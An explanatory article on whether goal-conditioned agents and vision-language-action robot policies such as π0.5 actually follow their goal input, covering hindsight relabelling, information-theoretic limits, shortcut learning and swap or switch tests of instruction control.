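# Whether goal-conditioned agents obey their goal input

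## What is a goal input, and what would obeying it mean?

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that takes two inputs, one describing its current situation and the other specifying what it should achieve there. Examples include a robot arm with a camera and a line of text such as "fetch the bottle", and a program that steers through a maze towards coordinates that a user types in. The text and the coordinates are goal inputs. Engineers like this arrangement because one trained system can do many jobs, with the user changing only the goal. A high success rate does not prove that the system acts on the goal, since an agent can often do the right thing without using the goal at all.

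### What the agent receives

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and produces an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A state is the full condition of the environment and an observation may show only part of it, but much of the work on goals treats the two as the same. After each action the agent may also get a reward, a number that scores what happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted.

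A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as well as the state s. Including g as an argument does not guarantee that the policy's actions depend on it. A network can receive g at every step and produce the same actions for every g, just as f(x, y) = 2x is a function of two variables whose value does not depend on y.

Goal inputs come in three main kinds. A target state describes how the world should look at the end. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave a simulated arm the position where a box or puck should come to rest, and *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used an image of the desired scene. An instruction is a sentence, such as "put the bowl on the plate". A target return is a desired score. For example, an agent that has learned from recorded games labelled with their final scores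 is given the number 500 and should play to finish with about that score.

Suppose a robot is in front of a table with a bowl and a bottle on it, both in view and within reach, and a person types which one the robot should fetch. Almost every problem that can occur with a goal input can occur in this example.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code for the goal and R_g is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. The policy receives only z_g, which in the table example is the typed sentence in numerical form. R_g is the check on whether the bottle arrived, and in the ordinary set-up it belongs to the experimenter. Colas and colleagues point out that the check gives the goal a meaning by defining success, and that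 the policy also gives it one through what it does when it receives the code. Nothing guarantees that these two meanings agree, and asking whether an agent obeys its goal input is more or less asking whether they do.

### How training connects the goal to the action

There are two common ways to train such a policy. In imitation learning, people or programs first record demonstrations, and the policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of robots that take instructions, give the loss for the simplest version, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning:

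L(θ) = E[ ‖π_θ(s, g) − a‖² ]

The average is over recorded steps, each with a state s, a goal g and the demonstrator's action a, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training lowers the loss by bringing the policy's action closer to the demonstrator's. The loss has no term for what the policy would do in the same state under another goal. If the recordings never pair this table with the request for the bowl, training does not directly constrain what the policy does when someone makes that request here.

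Most of the robot systems now under study are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate images to text. Developers usually train VLAs by imitation.

Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts its policy towards actions with higher expected return. To train for many goals, the experimenter makes the reward depend on the goal, so the agent gets a reward for lifting the bottle if the goal was the bottle, but not if it was the bowl. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. A later system, Horde, kept a separate value function for each goal, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state.

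In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection with a single function V(s, g; θ) that takes the goal as an input. They argued that goals resemble each other as much as states do, so a network that has learned the value of reaching one spot should be able to estimate the value of reaching the spot beside it. They trained the function only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth. This result depended on the network describing goals with the same features as states and having already encountered the states of the fourth room, and not every goal input meets these conditions.

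The practical obstacle was that agents rarely receive rewards of this kind. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. At n = 40 there are about a trillion possible strings, so an untrained agent will almost never receive anything but −1, and it learns nothing if every reward is the same.

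The remedy Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed was hindsight relabelling, which stores each episode twice. Suppose the robot has the goal "bottle on the tray" and leaves the bottle at the edge of the table. The algorithm first stores the episode with its original goal and failing rewards. It then stores a copy with the goal replaced by "bottle at the edge of the table" and the rewards recomputed, so that the copy counts as a success. In symbols, each step (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) enters memory once with the original goal g and once with g′ = m(s_T), where s_T is the final state and m maps a state to a goal it satisfies. In the bit-flipping task, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

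The same method works for instructions. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes relabeling an episode with sentences that are true of the states the agent reached. If the agent tries to fetch a bottle but ends up with a bowl in its gripper, the episode becomes an example of fetching the bowl. Yao and colleagues note that imitation learning can use this method too, because a demonstration of reaching one goal also shows how to reach every state along the way.

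Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. The bottle slides the same way whatever sentence the robot has received. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), a preprint, explains that the policy would in general have acted differently under g′, so the learning algorithm must be "off-policy", that is, able to learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Because the environment responds the same way under any goal, only the training signal can penalise a robot for neglecting its goal, and that signal is weak wherever the goal can already be inferred from the observation. A relabelled episode is not evidence of obedience, because its goal was chosen to match its outcome.

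### Four ways to fail at the same table

Suppose the person types "fetch the bottle" and the robot does not deliver it. At least four faults could cause this, and they need different repairs.

The robot may ignore the goal. Perhaps the table in front of it always appeared in training with the task of fetching the bowl, so it fetches the bowl whatever the instruction. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a preprint, describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, with the instruction masked throughout training. The model succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 96.2% for an otherwise identical model that had the instruction. This shows that the second model could ignore its instruction and lose about four percentage points, but not that it does ignore it.

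The robot may also misread the goal, so that the goal steers it towards the wrong thing. A target image of the bottle on the tray, for example, also contains the lighting, the position of the arm and the bowl in the background, and some rule has to determine which of these belong to the goal. A robot that moves its arm to match the picture but leaves the bottle where it was has responded to its goal input but misread it. Nair and colleagues observe that pixel-by-pixel distance between images does not correspond to any meaningful distance between situations, and they trained a network to compress images into a code whose distances were more useful. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that how designers represent a goal has a critical effect on how the policy interprets it.

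The hardest fault to spot is a remembered movement. Suppose the bottle stood on the left in every demonstration, but now the bowl stands there. Told to "fetch the bottle", the arm swings left and lifts the bowl. The instruction affected the movement, since "fetch the bowl" would have sent the arm right, but it triggered a stored motion rather than a search for the bottle. To an observer, the movement looks purposeful. *DeRail* (2026), a preprint on five robot policies, reports that they often continued with recognisable, task-like manipulation after experimenters altered the instruction. When the experimenters interfered with the camera image instead, the movements became erratic or smaller, so vision still shaped them. Even so, a fluent movement is poor evidence that the instruction selected it.

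A movement already under way can have the same effect. In the preprint *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the running example. They told π0.5, a publicly released VLA, to fetch a bowl from a stove, and once the arm had reached it, they asked for an identical bowl on a cabinet instead. The arm still carried the first bowl to a plate. Shortly before the switch, the part of the network that generates actions still gave the instruction 92% as much attention (the weight a network puts on a piece of its input) as at the start. They call the instruction "read but not used". Attention is an uncertain measure of reading, but in this case the instruction could clearly reach the part of the network that generates actions.

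Lastly, the robot may go for the bottle and drop it. In this case the goal input directed the robot, but the robot lacked the skill to finish. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a related distinction for agents in unfamiliar conditions, between a policy that becomes incompetent and one that competently pursues something unintended. Scoring only completed tasks blurs this distinction, so *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, counts committed approaches separately from completions. In one set of simulated trials, π0.5 committed to approaching a certain object 86.5% of the time and completed the task with it 69.5% of the time.

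### Three claims about one input

People who say that an agent "follows" its goal may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the agent is sensitive to the goal input, meaning that the input changes its behaviour. Another is that an observer can read the goal off the network's internal activity. The strongest is that the goal input controls behaviour, which is what obedience in the ordinary sense requires. The input has control if changing the goal, with everything else held fixed, changes behaviour towards the new goal.

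A policy can be sensitive to its instruction without obeying it, because any change in behavior counts as sensitivity. A robot that freezes on the word "bowl" is sensitive to its instruction, and so is one that brings the bowl when asked for the bottle and the bottle when asked for the bowl. An instruction can also be readable from the policy's network without being obeyed. The instruction enters the network as input, so some trace of it will probably survive inside, but that trace may have no effect on the motors. Researchers look for such traces with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some fact (here, which object the instruction named) from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it.

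Jiang and colleagues found policies for which the weaker claims held but the strongest mostly failed. They tested four robot models on LIBERO scenes with several objects in view. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the policy was sensitive to language. Linear probes recovered the named object accurately. But when they left the scene unchanged and named a different object that was visible and reachable, π0.5 went for the new object in 13.0% of trials and the old one in 86.5%. The other three models each went for the new object in at most 1.8% of trials. This is a single preprint, and each scene had been tied to one target in training, which is where one would expect policies to follow a new instruction least. Still, the results are enough to show that the weaker claims don't imply the strongest.

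For the bowl and the bottle, one can write control as a difference between two probabilities:

P(robot goes for the bottle | s, "bottle") − P(robot goes for the bottle | s, "bowl")

The value is 1 for an obedient robot and 0 for one that always goes for the bottle, though the second robot will succeed every time if nobody ever asks it for the bowl. The crossed-wire robot scores −1. The value depends on the state s, so an agent may obey in one scene, or at one moment, and not in another. It also doesn't show whether a goal input with full control states an objective or only selects one of several learned behaviours.

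Whether agents obey their goal input is of particular interest to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Ngo and colleagues describe present neural networks as effectively black boxes, and they treat it as an open question how far existing policies plan towards goals represented in their weights. If such goals exist, nobody can simply look them up. An explicit goal input seems to offer a way round this difficulty, because it sits outside the weights, where a person can inspect it before the agent acts and edit it if it is wrong. But this only helps if the input controls what the agent does. In the target-replacement trials, someone who used the new instructions to predict which object π0.5 would go for would have been wrong more than eight times in ten.

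## Why would training teach an agent to ignore its goal?

A robot that fetches the bowl regardless of the instruction may have learned exactly what its training data contained. People usually record demonstrations by repeating one task many times in the same scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that in such recordings a cabinet in view nearly always goes with "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". A network can then work out the task from the picture, so the instruction adds very little information. The amount it adds can be calculated, and is also the penalty a policy receives in training for ignoring its goal.

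### How much a goal can add

The entropy of the goal in a given state measures how uncertain the goal is. It equals −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g) bits, where p(g) is the probability of goal g in that state. Entropy is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely and 0 when only one goal ever occurs.

Imagine somebody going through the demonstrations with the instructions hidden and trying to guess them. H(G|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once this person has seen the state. H(G|A,S) is what remains once they have also seen the demonstrator's action. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

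I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|A,S) ≤ H(G|S)

This is how much the action reveals about the goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much the goal reveals about the action, which is the part a policy can use. The inequality holds because H(G|A,S) cannot be negative. If the picture alone determines the goal, H(G|S) is zero and the goal input adds no information about the action.

The actual value can be lower than the bound. Suppose the robot may have to put the bowl on the stove or on the plate. The picture doesn't show which task the robot has been given, but both begin with the same grasp, so the goal makes no difference to the action for the first few seconds.

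This number also measures how much ignoring the goal raises the lowest loss a policy can reach under a common imitation loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. The lowest average loss any policy can reach is H(A|S,G) with the state and the goal, and H(A|S) with the state alone. The difference is I(A;G|S), which cannot exceed H(G|S). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, a preprint by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), concludes that where H(G|S) is small, a policy that uses only vision does almost as well in training as one that also uses the instruction.

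Take the table with the bowl and the bottle, and suppose that 95% of the demonstrations in this scene fetch the bowl and 5% the bottle. The entropy is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

A robot that always fetches the bowl does the right task 95% of the time, as long as people keep asking for the two objects in the same proportions.

| Demonstrations (bowl / bottle) | Uncertainty about the goal | Right task if the robot always fetches the bowl |
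|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 100% / 0% | 0 bits | 100% |

The 95% in the middle row is an average, and it hides the fact that anyone who wants the bottle gets the bowl every time. (A policy that ignored the goal but copied the demonstrations faithfully would fetch the bottle at random in 5% of trials. It would do the right task in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them.)

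### What agents manage without a goal

Training an agent from the start without the goal input directly tests how far it can get with the observation alone. Much of this work uses LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks for a single robot arm. Spatial varies the position of the object to be fetched, Object varies which object it is, Goal varies the task within one kitchen, and Long has tasks with several stages. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

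Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on all four suites with the instruction removed and compared it with the ordinary version. They made the same comparison on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark.

| Test | Success without the instruction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
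| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The last row is the most informative because all ten Goal tasks start from the same kitchen. A policy without the instruction has to guess which task to do, and a random guess is right about 10% of the time. In the other suites, a scene usually belongs to one task. Li and colleagues mention at least one exception, a pair of Spatial tasks that share a layout and differ only in which of two identical bowls the robot should fetch. A policy without the instruction should get about one of these two right, which would lower its score on the suite by around ten points. That may account for the whole gap on Spatial.

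Xu and colleagues estimated H(G|S) by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a randomly chosen frame. On LIBERO data with ten instructions, the remaining uncertainty was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a blind guess among ten equally likely goals. Classifiers can be overconfident, so this figure is better read as "practically zero" than as a precise measurement. On their own pick-and-place data, with 75 instructions and random selections of objects, the figure was 0.072, which is far higher but still small.

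In some scenes the instruction may reduce success. In the preprint *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed language from a small policy on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of fifty tasks for a two-armed robot in which each scene identifies its task. Success rose from 75.78% to 78.50% in tidy scenes and from 73.36% to 76.06% in scenes with random visual variation. Each figure rests on 5,000 trials, but they trained with a single random seed, so a difference of under three points could be chance variation in training. It is safer to conclude that the policy did not need the instruction there. On LIBERO Goal, however, removing language from the same kind of policy cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%.

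The evidence from more varied data is less clear. Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings. The model without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the model with instructions. They call these losses comparable and see them as evidence of visual shortcuts even here, though the first is over 60% higher than the second. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the model without instructions succeeded in almost no trials, while the model with instructions succeeded in 55.2%. They interpret this as a visual shortcut failing in new surroundings, but it also suggests that the model with instructions had learned something from them that the images did not supply.

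### Why more demonstrations of the same kind do not help

Even LIBERO Goal is ambiguous only at first, when the arm could be about to do any of ten tasks. Once the arm is reaching for the wine bottle, the image shows which task is under way, and the instruction is redundant. Li and colleagues call the set of such states the committed region. A state s is committed if it occurs in the demonstrations with only one goal, written ĝ(s). Li and colleagues found that, for two tasks with identical starting layouts, a simple classifier could identify the task from image features with at least 96% accuracy after only ten control steps.

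Their Proposition 1 concerns what training can detect in these states. Take any policy π and build a second policy π̃ from it:

- π̃(a | s, g) = π(a | s, ĝ(s)) if s is committed
- π̃(a | s, g) = π(a | s, g) otherwise

In committed states, π̃ discards the goal it receives and uses the one the state implies. The proposition is that π and π̃ have exactly the same imitation loss.

π and π̃ have the same loss because the loss is an average over recorded steps, and the two policies incur the same penalty at each one. Outside the committed region, they are identical by construction. Inside it, the recorded goal must be ĝ(s), because no other goal occurs there in the recordings. π̃ therefore substitutes the same goal that π received and gives each action the same probability. The argument works for squared error, log-likelihood and the loss behind π0.5. Yet the policies may behave quite differently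 if someone changes the goal in a committed state, because only π can change course.

The problem depends on which states occur with which goals, not on the size of the dataset. More recordings of fetching the bottle only add more cases in which an arm beside the bottle goes with the word "bottle". The two losses differ only if the data includes cases in which the arm is beside the bottle and the request is for the bowl. When Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on recordings in which the instruction changed midway, it began to follow new instructions in committed states. This supports their claim that the problem is the data and not the network's capacity.

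Pooling many datasets may not help either. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. If each laboratory records its own few tasks in its own room, a policy can narrow down the task from the background alone.

Proposition 1 assumes a sharp boundary between committed and ambiguous states, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is gradual in real data. If one recording in a thousand shows a change of mind, the two losses are no longer exactly equal. The information-theoretic bound still applies, though, so the penalty for ignoring the goal is small instead of zero.

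### From indifference to neglect

π and π̃ have the same training loss, so a policy that used its instruction at every step would be just as good a solution. Equal loss alone therefore can't explain why an agent would learn to ignore its goal. The usual candidate explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest cue that fits the data.

The evidence for this tendency is strong in artificial settings. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the right answer perfectly, and the networks relied only on the simplest one. One dataset had 249 complex features and one simple one. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the network's score at a perfect 1.0, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to 0.5, which is chance. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias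 in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no rigorous general definition. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a robot policy with billions of parameters.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a 2026 preprint by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, offers an explanation consistent with the calculation in bits above. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule is known. A learner moves to a more complex rule only when that rule shortens the data by more than it adds in length. The experiments used a semi-synthetic benchmark, not robots, but the same reasoning can be applied to the table. With a 95/5 split, using the instruction saves up to 0.29 bits per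 decision, or about 2,900 bits over 10,000 independent decisions, which may well exceed the added length of a rule that reads the instruction. With a 100/0 split, the saving is zero however many demonstrations there are. If this is right, more data can help only where at least a little ambiguity remains without the instruction.

A policy can also rely on language and neglect a visual cue. In the preprint *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) added a visual tag during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that identified the task in every frame. The policy never learned to use the tag, which they attribute to the language pathway already fitting the data. In another preprint, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three of five VLAs returned to the place of the scene's original task when the experimenters named a different object. The other two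 went to where the newly named object had stood in training, so the instruction did affect their movement, but through a remembered location. It seems that a network may keep whichever sufficient cue it picks up first, and that which cue comes first depends on what it has already learned.

A second line of evidence is causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This gives a low training error but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. An identical network whose images leave out the dashboard has to use the view of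 the road instead, and drives well.

In a committed state, the arm's position is somewhat like the brake light. The demonstrator moved towards the bottle because of the instruction, and that movement put the arm beside the bottle, where its position predicts the next action very well. The parallel is imperfect because a robot needs to know where its arm is, while a driver never needs the brake light.

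De Haan and colleagues showed the effect in Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The imitator that saw it had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the one that didn't, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a video game, where a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without, yet averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. So the worse policy can score better on held-out demonstrations, the standard check in machine learning. More test data from the same source therefore won't reveal that an agent ignores its goal input, because that data contains the same redundancy.

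This evidence only partly supports the step from indifference to neglect. In Pong, the misleading cue lowered the error, whereas Proposition 1 describes an exact tie. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their remedy in simplified environments, with the misleading cue added on purpose. Still, both lines of work predict that a network will often ignore a cue it can do without.

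### Whether reading learned in one state carries over to another

One objection is that a policy might learn to use its instruction everywhere. Most datasets contain some ambiguous states where the policy has to use the instruction, and extending that to every state takes a single rule ("go to the named object"), which is arguably simpler than a rule for each kind of scene.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that when a simple feature predicts the answer for only some subgroups, image classifiers use it for those subgroups and keep relying on complex features for the rest. This gives some reason to suspect that a robot would similarly use its instruction where the scene is ambiguous and ignore it everywhere else.

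Xie and Alanwar found almost exactly this. They trained one policy on scenes where only language identified the task and scenes where the layout also identified it, then swapped the instruction for that of another task. The policy completed the instructed task in 98% of trials in the first kind of scene and 0% in the second. It had learned to use instructions, but it did not follow them when the layout also identified the task. In the second kind of scene, π0.5, a policy from a different family, carried out the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the training recipe affects how much a policy ignores a redundant cue.

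Results from committed states are also mixed. Li and colleagues measured what share of the necessary change of direction appears in a policy's next actions when the instruction changes. At the start of an episode, the share was about 0.9 for both π0.5 and π0, an earlier model of the same family. Twenty steps in, it was 0.01 for π0.5. For π0, it stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 through the approach and the grasp, although nothing in the training data required a response to the instruction there. π0's use of the instruction had therefore partly carried over to these states, but too little to complete the new task. The present evidence suggests that such carry-over is possible but unreliable.

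### What changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the experimenter can remove the redundancy between scene and goal by drawing the goal at random, independently of the scene. H(G|S) at the start of an episode then equals H(G), its maximum. The reward also depends on the goal, so an agent that ignores the goal gets less reward. If the bowl and the bottle are equally likely to be the goal, a robot that always fetches the bowl earns its reward only half the time. Imitation data provide no such penalty, because they record what the demonstrator did but not what would have been wrong.

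Designers do not always choose this independence. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that people ask to go to a door only when a door is visible. If a training program picks goals from whatever is in view, and each room contains one suitable object, the goal is again redundant. It also becomes redundant later in the episode. Once an agent has learned to head for the right object, its position reveals the goal, and from there it could ignore the goal input without losing any reward, for the same reason as in Proposition 1. Exploration works against this, because an agent that sometimes acts at random will occasionally end up beside the bottle when it should be fetching the bowl.

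A goal relabelled in hindsight depends on the trajectory and is no longer drawn independently. Suppose people ask for the bowl and the bottle equally often, and the robot ignores them and fetches the bowl 95% of the time. In the original records, the action is independent of the goal, so I(A;G|S) is zero and only the reward shows the failure. Relabelling each episode with the object that the robot actually fetched makes goal and action agree perfectly, but the goal carries only 0.29 bits of information about the action, because 95% of the new labels are "bowl". If the robot had fetched the bowl every time, all the labels would be the same and the goal would carry no information. Relabelling can therefore only teach an agent to distinguish between goals if its behaviour already varies. It helps to keep the original goals and their failing rewards in memory too, as Andrychowicz and colleagues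 did, because these record that fetching the bowl fails when the goal is "bottle".

The wording of the labels also matters. Glossop and colleagues used a vision-language model to write instructions for unlabelled navigation recordings by describing each trajectory. They warn that simply attaching these labels leaves a policy especially prone to ignoring language, because the recordings mostly show generic behaviour that the policy can predict from the image. They also computed short commands, such as "turn left", from the robot's motion. These are strongly tied to the action whatever the scene, and they report that a policy trained on them followed them very well.

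## How can one test whether a goal input controls behaviour?

An agent can reach a low training loss, and a good score on test data from the same source, while ignoring its goal. Detecting this requires changing the goal and observing how the agent behaves. There are several such tests, and an agent can pass most of them without obeying its goal.

The success rate is the weakest evidence because the experimenter changes neither the instruction nor the scene and only counts completed tasks. A high rate shows that the agent has the skill but not that it uses the goal input, and a low rate may only mean that the agent lacks skill.

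### Removing or corrupting the instruction

A blanking test removes a trained agent's goal input, for instance by sending an empty sentence, and measures how often the agent still does the original task. If success barely falls, the agent can do the task from the scene alone. It may still follow instructions when it receives them, and use a default only when the input is empty.

In *InstructMove*, a preprint that introduces a simulated benchmark, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes, each with six objects. When they removed the instruction, the arm still reached some object in every scene and lifted one in 64% of them. When they instead named a different object in each scene, the arm reached the new object in 72% of trials, compared with 74% for the object named originally. The instruction strongly affected which object the robot went for but had little effect on whether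 it grasped anything, so removing the instruction could make the robot seem to ignore language.

Blanking can also mislead in the other direction. If every training example came with a sentence, an empty one is itself an unfamiliar input, and the network may produce poor movements for that reason alone. A drop in success therefore shows sensitivity and not control. (The problem is smaller for agents whose training sometimes left the goal out.)

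The goal-free baseline avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a second agent without the goal from the start. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) kept each model's architecture and replaced one of its inputs with zeros. They argue that the usual comparison, with random choices or the most common answer, is too weak. On a set of questions about simulated houses, the full model scored 64.0%, while always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. A model with only the question scored 48.8%, and one with only the images scored 44.2%, so comparing the full model only with the most common answer would overstate the benefit of combining the question with the images.

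The baseline is a different network, however, so an equal score does not show that the goal-conditioned agent ignores its goal. If the goal-conditioned agent scores much higher, it is probably using the goal, though perhaps only in the first seconds of an episode.

Other tests replace the instruction with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues either swapped the object names for random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. On LIBERO Goal, π0.5's success fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with unrelated sentences. With random nouns, the rest of the instruction may have been enough to identify many of the tasks. Nonsense has no correct response, so this test can only reveal whether the robot is sensitive to the instruction. Counting successes at the original task can also hide what the robot did instead. In one trial in *DeRail*, the arm responded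 to an altered instruction by grasping an object that belonged to a different task, which would be counted as the same failure as not moving at all.

Naming an object that isn't in the scene is more informative, because there is a right response, which is to leave everything alone. Zhao and colleagues tried this too, and π0.5 reached for some object in 99 of the 100 scenes.

Paraphrasing an instruction changes its words but not its goal, so the agent's behaviour should stay the same. A policy that behaves differently is relying on particular wording. An agent can pass this test by ignoring all instructions, so passing is weak evidence by itself that the goal controls behaviour. Paraphrases are more useful for checking whether another result depends on wording. In the preprint *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026), real robots did worse when an instruction described an object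 by its spatial properties than when it named the object directly, and the gap persisted when the experimenters reworded both kinds of instruction.

### Swapping one goal for another

In a swap test, the experimenter keeps the scene the same but gives the agent a different goal to pursue in it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a preprint, adapted LIBERO for this by pairing its existing scenes with alternative instructions that the robot could carry out.

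The swap is a causal intervention. In the recordings, the word "bottle" and the movement towards the bottle occur together, perhaps only because both go with the same scene. An experimenter who sets the goal by hand breaks the link between scene and goal. In the notation of causal inference, the test compares P(behaviour | s, do(g)) for two values of g, where "do" means that the experimenter set g instead of letting the situation determine it.

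The two runs should start from the same state and use the same random seed, so that any difference between them must come from the goal. Without a shared seed, two runs can differ even under one instruction, because policies such as π0.5 generate their actions from random noise. Li and colleagues paired their trials this way, and the runs in a pair coincide until the instruction changes. Averaging over many unpaired trials also works, but it needs more of them and doesn't show which trials changed.

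The test also has some conditions:

- Both goals must be feasible. If the bottle is out of reach, a robot that leaves it alone has not disobeyed.
- The robot must have learned both skills, and preferably be able to use them in this scene. Having seen an object in training does not guarantee that the robot can pick it up from where it now stands. Li and colleagues checked this by running both of their tasks from the start in the same layout, and π0.5 completed all 120 runs.
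- Pursuit and completion need separate scores, for the old target as well as the new one. A robot that stands still and one that delivers the bowl have both failed to bring the bottle, but only the second carried on with the old task.

Swapping goals in both directions also helps, because a robot that always fetches the bottle will pass a test that only changes the goal from bowl to bottle. When Li and colleagues swapped the goal at the start of an episode, π0.5 followed all ten swaps from alphabet soup to salad dressing, but only one of ten in the reverse direction.

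### An invented example

Suppose the table with the bowl and the bottle nearly always went with the request for the bowl in training. An experimenter runs 100 trials under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Instruction | Result in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| "Fetch the bowl" | 95 successes |
| None | 90 successes at fetching the bowl |
| "Fetch the bottle" | 10 pursuits of the bottle, 85 of the bowl, 5 of neither |

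The 95 successes show that the robot can fetch the bowl from this table. They say nothing about why it does so.

The 90 successes show that the robot rarely needs the instruction here. They don't establish that it is sensitive to the instruction at all, because a difference of five in 100 could easily be chance. Even if the trials were paired and all five changes went the same way, a result that one-sided would come up by chance about one time in sixteen. A fall to 40 would have demonstrated sensitivity, but the experimenter still wouldn't know whether the robot would bring the bottle if someone asked for it.

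Only the last row is evidence about control. When asked for the bottle, the robot pursued it in 10% of trials. When asked for the bowl, it fetched the bowl in 95% of trials, so it pursued the bottle in at most 5%. The difference between these two probabilities of pursuing the bottle is therefore between 0.05 and 0.10, whereas for an obedient robot it would be 1. Sampling error hardly matters, because with 100 trials the true rate of pursuing the bottle when asked for it is probably between 6% and 17%. The goal input does seem to have some effect, since the robot pursued the bowl in at least 95 trials when asked for the bowl but in 85 when asked for the bottle, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

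It is useful to record which object the robot pursues, because never having learned to grasp bottles could explain failed grasps but would not by itself explain 85 trips to the bowl. If the last row had shown 88 pursuits of the bottle and 7 of the bowl, the robot would largely obey and only default to the bowl when given no instruction. The first two rows would be the same in either case.

### Switching the goal midway

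Swapping the goal at the start of an episode tests the agent when the scene is most ambiguous. Switching it mid-task can test the agent in states where it is already committed to one goal and training gives it no reason to use the goal input.

*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes an exhaustive version. The robot starts one task, the experimenter changes the instruction at a sampled moment to each of the other tasks in turn, and the score is the share of runs that complete the new task. With ten tasks, nine alternatives to each, about twenty switching times and ten repeats, this takes about 18,000 runs. Three vision-language-action models (VLAs) that each completed over 90% of single tasks scored only 25% to 40% on this test.

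The tasks must share one scene, as the preprint *Imagining Recovery* (2026) points out. If each task has its own layout, then when the instruction is switched, either the new instruction refers to something the scene doesn't contain or the scene changes too.

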